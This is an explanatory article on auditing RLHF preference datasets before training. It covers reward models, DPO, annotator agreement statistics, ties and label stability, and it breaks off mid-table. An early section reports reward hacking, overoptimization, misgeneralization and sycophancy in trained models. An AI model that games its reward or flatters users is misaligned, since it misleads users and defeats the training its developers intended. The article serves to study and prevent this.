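# Auditing a preference dataset before training when no ground truth exists

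## What a preference dataset records, and what counts as an error in it

A preference dataset is a collection of judgments about which of two answers from a language model is better. Developers use these datasets late in a model's training to teach qualities that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as helpfulness, tact or caution. Most people call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though another language model now often supplies the judgments. An audit looks for faults in the judgments before developers train on them. Preference data seldom comes with right answers, so an auditor usually can't check a sample of labels against them, as one would in most of machine learning. Instead, the auditor checks whether the labels are consistent with one another and looks for patterns in them.

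### From a pair to a trained model

A preference dataset is made up of preference pairs. Each pair contains at least a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*). The annotator who gives the label may be a person or a model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes a real pair from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. In it, a user asks who the South African president is. One response is just "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, then adds that political positions can change and that the user should check recent sources. The annotator preferred the second response, which had the right president but was also longer and more cautious. The label does not record which of these differences led to the choice.

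The label also omits how good the responses were and how strongly the annotator preferred one. Lambert points out in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response is only better than the one shown beside it; both may be wrong. Annotators also often answer on a graded scale. Anthropic's early work used eight steps, from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B, with no option for a tie, and then reduced the answer to a binary label for training, which removed the difference between a slight preference and a strong one.

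The standard route from pairs to a trained model has two stages. First the developers train a reward model, usually a language model whose last layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number, the score r. They fit the scores under an assumption that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, now known as the Bradley–Terry model. The chance that response A beats response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

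P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average over all pairs of

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the model scores the chosen response one point higher than the rejected one, the pair contributes a loss of 0.31. If the model scores it one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and its gradient with respect to the scores is 2.7 times as large. So a mislabelled pair that the model would otherwise have got right has more influence than a correctly labelled one. Liu and colleagues also stress that only differences between scores are meaningful. Adding five points to every response's score does not change the loss.

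The Bradley–Terry model treats a preference label as partly random, so a surprising label is not necessarily an error. When two responses' scores differ by one point, the model predicts that annotators will pick the lower-scored one 27% of the time. Shen and colleagues instead model label noise as a fixed probability that the chosen and rejected responses are swapped, however clear the comparison. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, keep the noise inside the Bradley–Terry formula, where it mainly affects close comparisons. These two kinds of noise are hard to tell apart in a dataset with only one label per pair.

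In the second stage the developers train the policy, the language model itself, to produce responses that score well. They do not let it chase the score freely, because the reward model is unreliable on responses unlike those it learned from. The usual objective is to maximize

average score − β × KL(policy, reference)

The reference is the model the policy started from, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference.

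Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. For any given score function, the policy that maximizes the objective above has a known form: it takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turn this around and the score equals β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference's, plus a term that is the same for every response to that prompt. The extra term cancels when one score is subtracted from another, and Bradley–Terry needs only the subtraction. The developers can therefore put the log-ratios directly into the loss:

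loss = −log σ(β × [log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected])

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one. The log-ratios are +0.69 and −0.69, their difference is 1.39, and the implied chance that the chosen response wins is σ(0.139), or about 53%. The loss is therefore still high, and further training can reduce it by widening the gap. DPO makes the same assumption about labels as the two-stage route, but faults in the labels can reach the policy without first passing through a reward model that an auditor could inspect.

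### How optimizing a flawed reward goes wrong

Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing what the developers wanted. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning against a proxy reward. On 320 held-out questions, its answers grew by an average of 86 words and used more citations and legal jargon. Its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, as 141 answers changed from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right.

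In overoptimization, the score used in training keeps rising while quality by a better standard falls. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a cheap language model as the judge that supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, they also graded the policy with a stronger judge not used in training. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then declined while the training judge's score continued up to 72%. Constant generosity in the training judge can't explain this divergence, because it would raise all of that judge's scores by the same amount. The divergence could, however, arise if the stronger judge's errors changed along with the policy, so Yang and colleagues also examined which criteria the training judge was wrongly marking as satisfied.

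The reward in that experiment came from a checklist, but Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall in 2023 with reward models trained on preference pairs. Aouad and colleagues have since modeled how the achievable gain in true quality depends on the amount of data. In their model, the gain grows roughly as the square root of either the permitted divergence from the reference or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Even when data is the limit, adding more helps little, because going from 50,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the square root of the logarithm by only about 3%.

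Misgeneralization occurs when a trained model applies a pattern from the data in situations where nobody wanted it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an unusually clear case. A reward meant to encourage ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality also favoured metaphors about goblins and gremlins. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without those instructions. The fault was again in a reward signal, though OpenAI notes that such a habit can spread further when developers reuse the model's outputs as preference data.

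Preference labels can cause problems on their own, because human raters tend to favour longer answers and answers that agree with them. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace both padded responses and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to reward models that learned to associate length and agreement with rater preference. It is not obvious whether these preferences are mistakes that an audit should count.

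### Wrong by what standard?

Lambert explains in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that developers use preferences when a task has no right answer. They don't need an annotator's opinion when they can check a response, such as whether a maths solution is correct or whether text is in lower case. No such check can decide which of two poems about a goldfish is better. The label also combines many qualities into one choice, so two careful people who agree that A is more accurate and B is kinder can still choose differently.

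What makes a label wrong depends on the annotator's role. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Annotators may be an *extension* of the designers, judging thousands of cases as the designers would if they had the time. They may supply *evidence*, either about facts (is this dose correct?) or about what a community believes or prefers (would people find this offensive?). Or they may have *authority*, as a representative group whose decision counts because of who they are.

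In one example, a user asks for the lyrics of a popular song that contains a slur. Response A quotes the line in full, and response B replaces the slur with asterisks. The annotator prefers A, although the designers' guidelines call for asterisks.

If the annotator is an extension of the designers, this is an error, and the designers can overrule it without a second thought. If the annotator is evidence about community standards, it is one person's reaction, honestly recorded. Should 40% of the public prefer A, then a dataset in which 40% of such labels favour A is accurate, and "correcting" them would make it less so. And if the annotator has authority, the label is a vote, and it is no more mistaken than a vote for the losing side. (Coyne himself would treat offensive words in music as a question of community standards.)

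The readings can also conflict when the designers are the ones who are wrong. Suppose they are mistaken about a drug dose, and an annotator who is a pharmacist marks the correct dose as better. Her label is an error if she is supposed to apply the designers' judgment, but it is correct as evidence about the facts, and the designers should change their minds.

Projects differ on this. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from 2022, to their own preferences, and they counted it against prospective annotators if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's researchers, in the same year, let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement, so an annotator rejected by OpenAI for disagreeing could have been kept by Anthropic. Coyne classes OpenAI's approach as extension and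 Anthropic's as evidence, though he finds elements of other roles in both. Classification is harder when a language model judges responses by a written list of principles, because the choice of principles extends the designers' views, while how the model interprets them comes from its training text.

Coyne concludes that checks should match the role the labels play. Labels meant as an extension of the designers' judgment can be compared with the designers' own answers. Agreement between annotators is a sensible check for an extension or for evidence about facts, but it is misleading for community preferences or authority, where the dataset may need to include disagreement.

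Projects rarely state the role annotators should take. InstructGPT's instructions asked for outputs that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and an annotator could reasonably wonder whether to judge that by company policy, public opinion or their own views. Annotators working on the same dataset may have answered differently. The label noise rate (the share of labels that differ from what the annotation was meant to capture) has no definite value until someone chooses an interpretation, so the auditor has to choose one and state it, perhaps a different one for tone than for medical accuracy.

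### Reliability, validity and predictive validity

A label is reliable if it would be the same on a second occasion, or from a second annotator given the same task. It is valid if it measures what the annotation was meant to measure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the difference, in which one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each may label consistently, so repeating the questions won't reveal that they interpret the word differently. To find that out, an auditor has to interview annotators about how they read the criteria, or test statistically whether the same items function differently across groups.

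In an extreme case, annotators who always choose the longer response would pass every consistency check. They would agree with one another, repeat their own labels, and never produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because lengths have an order. But a model trained on their labels would learn only to write more. Unreliability still limits validity, because if an annotator's choice on the same pair changes, at most one of the two labels can be the intended one.

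Predictive validity describes the audit's measurements rather than the labels. It is how well a number computed before training predicts what the trained model will do. Reliable and valid labels do not guarantee it. Developers train a reward model to classify preferences accurately, but an accurate reward model does not necessarily produce a good policy, and Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". A statistic about the dataset is even further removed from the policy. Ghafouri and colleagues argue strongly for measuring consistency but leave open whether filtering labels by their diagnostics improves the reward model.

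### What the file allows an auditor to check

A file with only prompts, responses and labels supports some diagnostics. Most of the others need information that somebody must have decided to collect.

| What the file contains | What an auditor can examine |
|---|---|
| Prompts, two responses, one label each | Which features of responses the labels favour; which labels a trained model finds implausible |
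| Labels from several annotators on the same pair | Agreement between annotators and, with further assumptions, the label noise rate |
| Annotator identities | Whether a pattern comes from everyone or from a few people |
| The same pair shown again to the same annotator | Stability within an annotator |
| The order in which the responses appeared | Whether position on the screen sways the choice |
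| Reworded versions of the same item | Whether surface wording sways the choice |
| Three or more responses per prompt, compared in every combination | Cyclic preferences |
| Timestamps | Rushed answers, drift over weeks, the gap between repeats |
| Strength of preference | Whether disagreement is confined to close calls |
| The instructions given to annotators | Which reading of "error" applies |

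Public files tend to include only the first few items on this list. Ghafouri and colleagues chose the two datasets they studied partly because more widely used ones lack the repeated items, reworded versions or time data that their checks require. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have released all of its human preference data and their methods for collecting it.

Suppose, then, that an auditor receives a somewhat better file than usual. Call it the example file. It is invented, and it has these properties:

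- It holds 50,000 preference pairs.
- A second annotator labelled 1,000 of the pairs and gave the same label as the first on 730 of them.
- For 300 prompts there are three responses, compared in all three ways, which makes 900 comparisons. On 40 of these prompts the labels form a cycle.
- When one response agrees with an opinion the user has stated and the other does not, and the two are otherwise equal, the one that agrees wins 60% of the time.

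The 73% match is realistic, since Shen and colleagues quote the same figure for general instruction-following tasks. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% win rate for agreeing with the user corresponds to a score advantage of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points. That advantage is a systematic bias in the labels if the annotators stood in for designers who wanted candid answers, but it may reflect the annotators' decision if they were a representative panel with the authority to decide how a model should talk to people.

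## Agreement between annotators

The example file's two annotators chose the same response on 730 of the 1,000 pairs they both labeled, so their percent agreement is 73%. Auditors usually correct this figure for chance before interpreting it, because two people flipping coins would match on about half the pairs.

### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement that guessing would produce, p_e:

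κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 when annotators always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. For each label, the rates at which the two annotators give it are multiplied together, and p_e is the sum of these products. If both annotators in the example file pick response A half the time, p_e is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Kappa is then (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.46, which means their agreement is 46% of the way from chance to perfect.

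Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between different annotators' labels for the same pair, and D_e is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole file. Here D_o is 0.27, D_e is just over 0.50, and alpha is also 0.46. Basic kappa needs two annotators who labelled the same items, whereas alpha works for any number of annotators, even if each labelled a different part of the file. With alpha, the auditor also decides how much each kind of disagreement counts, which helps when annotators answer on a graded scale.

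Kappa and alpha differ when annotators favor different options. If the first annotator picks A 60% of the time and the second only 40%, this difference lowers Cohen's p_e to 0.48 and raises kappa to 0.48. Alpha is calculated from the pooled labels, which are still evenly split, so it stays at 0.46.

Kappa changes much more when both annotators lean toward the same label. Suppose A is always a new model's response, B is always the old model's, and both annotators pick A 80% of the time. Chance agreement is then 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and the same 73% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.16. If the auditor randomly shuffles which response in each pair is labeled A, kappa returns to 0.46, though the annotators' preferences haven't changed. Both values are legitimate, but the lower one discounts agreement that could come from both annotators usually preferring the new model. The higher one is probably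 the better choice for reward-model data, because a reward model's input doesn't include which model wrote a response.

### Ties and graded answers

Ties can move the figure just as far. Imagine that the example file's annotators had had a "tie" button, that each used it on 200 of the 1,000 shared pairs, and that each split the rest evenly between A and B. They pick the same response on 560 pairs and opposite responses on 100. On 60 pairs both say tie, and on 280 only one does. Without the button, if annotators who saw no difference had picked at random, these opinions would give exactly the file's 73%. With it, the result depends on the auditor's bookkeeping:

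| How the auditor treats a tie | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| As a third answer | 62% | 0.41 |
| As a point halfway between A and B | – | 0.58 (weighted) |
| As half a match if only one annotator says tie | 76% | – |
| As a reason to drop the pair | 85% | 0.70 |
| As compatible with any answer | 90% | – |

The weighted kappa in the second row weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two answers, so a disagreement between A and B counts four times as much as one between A and a tie. The same method works for scales that run from "much better" to "slightly better".

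Papers treat ties differently, so a figure such as "81% agreement" means little without knowing how ties were counted. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports human agreement of 63% with ties included, where random judges would reach 33%, and 81% with ties excluded. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) gives half credit for a tie and reports 72%. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) reports several figures for the same labels, including 59% when annotators had to match exactly, 81% when "no preference" was compatible with any label, and a weighted kappa of 0.40.

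### How often people agree

Some agreement figures still used as reference points are several years old, and they don't all compare the same groups of people. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that OpenAI's annotators, who compared summaries of Reddit posts, agreed with the researchers 77% of the time on the subset with the most researcher labels, and an estimated 73% over the whole training set. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time on that same subset. These figures exclude comparisons on which either person was indifferent.

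*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports that the annotators who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group, hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening did not appear to increase agreement.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports average agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers on about 320 test examples. This low figure for Anthropic's helpful–harmless data is therefore not a measure of agreement between annotators. The researchers called it poor compared with the summarization and InstructGPT figures. They also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

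Later work covers more kinds of task. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) compared votes by the public with those of experts, who were graduate students. *VisionArena* (2024) did the same for questions about images, and *BigCodeArena* (2025) for code. *HREF* (2024) used annotators who had passed a test on clear-cut pairs. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) used specialists in dietetics and mental health, and *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used three PhD students to judge answers in Chinese.

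| Source | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Chatbot Arena* | Public with experts | 73–83% |
| *Chatbot Arena* | Experts with each other | 79% and 90%, on two sets |
| *VisionArena* | Public with experts | 56% with ties, 72% without |
| *VisionArena* | Experts with each other | 59% with ties, 77% without |
| *HREF* | Screened annotators with each other | 67% on average, 60–74% by type of task |
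| *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* | Specialists with each other | 75% in dietetics, 72% in mental health |
| *BigCodeArena* | Original voters with two experts | 80% and 86% (kappa 0.61 and 0.72) |
| *BigCodeArena* | Experts with each other | 83% (kappa 0.67) |
| Jin and colleagues | PhD students with each other | 77–80% |

Agreement tends to be highest among annotators who had a way to check the responses. Chatbot Arena's experts spent three to five minutes on each pair and looked up claims with a search engine, and BigCodeArena's experts ran the code. Screening annotators with a test helped less. HREF's annotators had to get at least nine of ten easy pairs right before they could start, but they agreed on only two thirds of the pairs in the actual task.

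Some studies compare each annotator with an average of others. An average is steadier than any one person, so agreement with it can exceed the agreement between two people. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated 900 responses from AI assistants, and individuals matched the mean of the other raters with an alpha of only 0.32. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from language models, model judges matched the mean of two experts better than the experts matched each other on one quality, but the researchers caution against concluding that the models were the better judges.

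### Why annotators disagree

A kappa of 0.46 could come from annotators who click without reading, from responses that are almost equally good, from instructions that people interpret differently, or from people who want different things. The cause matters because an auditor would replace a careless annotator but might want to preserve a disagreement about values.

Annotators often disagree on close pairs even when neither makes a mistake. If two annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and share the same scores, each picks a response with a one-point lead 73% of the time, so they agree on 0.73² + 0.27², or 61%, of such pairs. With a two-point lead, they agree on 79%. The summarization researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same model, and 80% when one came from a weaker model and the other from a person. In the MT-Bench data, agreement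 between GPT-4 and people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap in quality between the two models widened.

Carelessness also contributes to disagreement. *Chatbot Arena* attributes most disagreement between its experts to prompts without a right answer, and most of the extra 5–10 points of disagreement between the public and the experts to mistakes and overlooked factual errors. Discussion between annotators is one way to find such oversights. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), raters judged critiques alone, then spent seven to eight hours in meetings, with instructions to change a rating only for reasons related to the argument itself. The great majority of large disagreements shrank to a gap of 0.3 or less between any two raters. In one case, raters largely agreed on how strong a critique was while holding opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. In the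 summarization work, too, agreement between researchers reached about 95% where they had discussed the comparisons, though *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) advises caution about that number. The caution makes sense because people in a meeting also defer to one another.

Disagreement caused by unclear instructions is different, because it drops sharply when someone rewrites them. In *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset, the researchers and annotators at first disagreed about whether a factually wrong answer could be harmless, and about how an assistant should handle topics such as gun control. The researchers blamed overly simple criteria, and revising them raised agreement by about 15%. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. Almost daily contact with the annotators and a rule that rejected batches below 90% must have contributed.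 This is a success if the annotators were meant to apply the designers' judgment, but if they were meant to represent the public, those two months would have trained them to replace the public's view with the designers'.

Agreement can be higher still with a careful codebook. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) had five researchers identify which human value each text expressed, and after several rounds of discussion they reached an alpha of 0.85. But people can agree more easily on which value a text expresses than on which of two texts is better. The wording of the question affects agreement even among experts. In *What Users Cannot See*, the same two experts had a kappa of 0.80 on a quality called Soothe, 0.69 on Reframe and 0.40 on Endorse, though with 60 examples the kappa for Endorse could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

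The most detailed attempt to sort real disagreements by cause is by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*. They obtained the individual labels behind two datasets, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs, four annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators each). Weighted kappa was 0.27 and 0.39. After setting aside cases where annotators expressed only ties or slight preferences, they found people on opposite sides in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. They then read samples of these and assigned causes, often more than one per pair:

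| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
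| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste and that treating it as noise is a mistake. This conclusion is less secure than it sounds because the researchers assigned the causes of disagreement themselves, afterwards.

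When two responses differ in length, a careless click looks the same as a disagreement about length. Telling them apart requires asking the same annotator again, since annotators should repeat a real preference but not a mistake. The researchers agreed only moderately on the causes of disagreement, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

They also found that the public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with high disagreement, so an auditor who computes agreement from that file will get a number that is too high. Majority labels similarly hide disagreement when they are used to train a reward model. A reward model they trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores put the two responses 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed, and still 1.22 points apart when annotators were split.

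Disagreement also depends on how annotators are asked to judge. Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 students judge 720 pairs from Anthropic's data twice, once by comparing the two responses and once by rating each response alone. Overall agreement was similar, but the pairs that caused strong disagreement in one format were mostly different from those in the other, with an overlap of only 0.25. This suggests that close calls don't explain all the disagreement, since they should have been difficult in both formats. But each pair had only two annotators, so a single disagreement is a noisy sign of difficulty, and some of the mismatch must be due to chance.

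### Useful labels with low agreement

Labels with low agreement can still be useful if the errors are random. Reidsma and Carletta (2008) showed this in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* by simulating annotators, which let them know the correct labels, as they could not with a real dataset. They generated 3,000 items, each with one five-valued feature and one of five labels, and varied the strength of the link between feature and label in eight steps. They then corrupted the labels to imitate human mistakes, in 200 versions with kappas from 0 to 1. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted items and tested it on the other 1,000, first against the corrupted labels, as a real project would have to, and then against the correct ones.

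When the simulated annotator's mistakes were random, the network scored higher against the correct labels than against the corrupted ones, because some of its apparent errors were correct answers on items the annotator had mislabeled. The network tolerated random mistakes even at very low kappas, since they contain no pattern to learn.

Judging text is much harder than a task with one feature, but preference data shows signs of the same effect. Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers who labeled its training data did. In the summarization work, leaving out annotators with poor agreement did not improve the reward model, and taking the majority label from three annotators raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

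Selecting comparisons for high agreement can harm the reward model. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) trained four reward models on 2,000 summary comparisons each. One set had the highest agreement available, one had the lowest, one had a spread of agreement levels, and one was drawn at random. The spread gave the most accurate reward model, and the lowest-agreement set gave clearly the worst. Gooding and Mansoor explain the spread's advantage by arguing that people agree most when one response is obviously better, and that a model learns only superficial lessons from such pairs. Scores from the high-agreement model tracked expert ratings of factual consistency far better than scores from the spread model, which did better on coherence and relevance. Only one model was trained on each set, so these differences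 are suggestive at best.

### Bad labels with high agreement

Reidsma and Carletta ran the simulation again with annotators who overused the rarest of the five labels. The network learned this overuse along with the real pattern, so its score on test labels with the same bias overstated its accuracy. When the real link between feature and label was very strong, the score was inflated only below a kappa of about 0.55. With moderate and strong links, it was inflated at kappas that researchers commonly accept, and with a weak link, it could be inflated even above 0.8.

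In preference data the equivalent of an overused label is a shared habit such as picking the longer response, and such a habit raises agreement. Suppose two annotators each choose the better response 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, of pairs. Now let both of them pick the longer response on some share of the pairs, and let the longer response be the better one only half the time:

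| Share of pairs judged by length | Agreement | Kappa | Labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.5% | 0.25 | 75% |
| 28% | 73% | 0.46 | 68% |
| 47% | 80% | 0.60 | 63% |
| 73% | 90% | 0.80 | 57% |

Each step raises agreement while making the labels worse. The second row matches the example file exactly. Two annotators with no shared habit who were each right 84% of the time would also match it, so an auditor cannot tell from agreement alone which of these files they have.

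Real annotators share blind spots. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), crowdworkers compared answers in which researchers had planted faults. On the Elo scale used in chess, short answers with several major factual errors were rated 955 and short correct answers 963, which means the correct answers would win about 51% of the time. Experts caught the factual errors more often, but they preferred long answers more strongly than the crowdworkers did. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that did not work. Nobody had asked them to check facts, and two annotators who both leave the link unclicked will agree. Language models used as annotators can agree closely with one another but match experts less often than humans do. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024), language models matched domain experts about 64% of the time, compared with 70% for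 human annotators.

### The 0.6 and 0.8 thresholds

Many researchers read a kappa above 0.6 as substantial agreement, as *BigCodeArena* does, and treat 0.8 as the threshold for reliable data. According to Reidsma and Carletta, the 0.8 comes from a remark Krippendorff made in 1980 about content analysis, in which researchers hand-code texts and look for correlations between the codes. He observed that these correlations tended not to be significant when agreement was below 0.8. Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, recommended kappa to computational linguists, who adopted the 0.8 threshold too but mostly forgot Krippendorff's caveat that the disagreement had to be random. Craggs and McGee Wood (2005) noticed that people also disagreed about what the statistic was for, with some treating it as a measure of accuracy and others as a measure of objectivity.

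For two equally common labels, a kappa of 0.6 means 80% agreement and 0.8 means 90%. By this conversion, kappa is 0.45 for the InstructGPT annotators and 0.44 for the summarization annotators. Both are below the 0.6 threshold, yet OpenAI trained successful models on both datasets. The labels in the last row of the table above pass the 0.8 threshold but are barely better than coin flips. I don't see a reason to use either threshold to accept or reject a preference dataset.

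Krippendorff's advice to look for structure in the disagreement is more useful. Reidsma and Carletta's test, which checks whether two annotators' labels are related on the items where they disagree, doesn't work for preference pairs without ties, because one label always determines the other. An auditor can instead test whether some feature of the responses predicts which one each annotator chose. The example file has 270 disagreements. If the two annotators cared equally about length, the first would have picked the longer response in about 135 of them, give or take 16. A count of 190 would mean that the first annotator favors length more than the second. A count of 135 is less informative, because two annotators who both strongly favor length would produce it too.

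## Whether the same annotator gives the same answer twice

The example file's annotators disagreed on 270 pairs. To separate lasting differences in taste from answers that would change on a second try, the auditor has to know how often each annotator repeats their own answer.

Suppose that on a given pair the first annotator picks response A with probability p₁ and the second with probability p₂, and that neither remembers earlier answers. The first annotator repeats their own choice with probability p₁² + (1 − p₁)², and the two annotators agree with probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Averaging the two annotators' repeat rates and subtracting their agreement leaves

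average repeat rate − agreement = average of (p₁ − p₂)²

Both annotators could relabel the 1,000 shared pairs a week later. If they repeat themselves 73% of the time, as often as they agree with each other, the difference between the two rates is zero and they have the same leanings on every pair. If they repeat themselves 90% of the time, the difference is 0.17. Their probabilities of choosing a given response then typically differ by about 0.41, so they must want different things or read the instructions differently.

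People sometimes change their minds about which answer they prefer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, where one answer used stored facts about them and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons and preferred the same answer in 51 of them (68%). They repeated 74% of the choices they had first called "much better" and 59% of those they had called "slightly better". With so few comparisons, that gap could be chance, but the researchers dropped all slight preferences before training and testing their reward model. A move to "about the same" counted as a change, so some of the changes may have been milder than a reversal.

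Annotators can also be much more consistent with themselves than with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they rated a pair again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. Between annotators, alpha was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form. The comparison is a little unfair because alpha penalizes one-point differences, which the repeat test counted as consistent.

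### Four tests of stability

Ghafouri and colleagues describe four ways to test whether an annotator's answers are stable:

| Test | What the dataset must contain | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the item later | The same item, judged twice by the same annotator | No settled preference, or a careless answer |
| Reword it | Two versions with the same meaning | A judgment built from surface cues |
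| Swap the responses | The same pair in both orders, or a record of a randomized order | Skimming, or a pull toward one position |
| Compare related items | Several items per annotator that involve the same value | No coherent position on that value |

For binary choices, the first three tests measure the share of items the annotator answered the same way both times. On a 100-point scale, Ghafouri and colleagues count two scores as the same if they are within 15 points of each other. The last test uses the correlation between an annotator's scores on related items.

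An annotator who remembers an item can repeat the answer without judging it again. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore recommend showing at least 20 other items before repeating one, and preferably repeating it in a separate session. They suggest 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator, which is enough to find someone answering at random but not to rank the others. With 20 repeated items, the measured rate for an annotator whose true rate of giving the same answer is 80% has a standard error of 9 percentage points.

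Rewording is harder to do well, because the two versions must mean the same thing. "Is this response accurate and complete?" adds a criterion to "Is this response accurate?" Even wording that seems equivalent can change answers. Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements or "allow" them. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes a similar effect in labeling. Annotators who answered two questions about each tweet on one screen called 40.0% of the tweets offensive, compared with 33.8% under one alternative ordering of the questions. This shows that the layout changed the group's answers, but the same people would have to see both versions to show which individuals it affected.

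The order test also needs planning. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The researchers could not tell whether annotators favored the later position or stronger models had supplied more of the second responses. Randomizing the order would have settled the question. Showing each pair again in reverse, as *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) did with human annotators, also shows which choices depend on position. Model annotators often fail this test. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), the judges kept their verdict after a swap in only 64.8% of comparisons.

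Randomizing which response comes second also limits the effect of any preference for that position. The preference then adds only random noise, whereas it would systematically favor a model whose responses always came second.

### When there is no preference to record

These tests come from survey research, where researchers have long worried that people may answer questions they have no opinion about. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same policy question months apart gave close to random answers, which he called non-attitudes. Later researchers found that adding a "don't know" option greatly changes survey results, which suggests that many people answer just to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

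The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference from whatever considerations come to mind when they are asked for it. This would explain why people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate". A constructed preference still reflects things the person cares about, but a different question could have brought other considerations to mind.

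Ghafouri and colleagues apply both ideas to preference data and sort annotators' responses into four categories:

| Category | What happened | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator had no preference but had to answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator formed a view on the spot from whatever stood out | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
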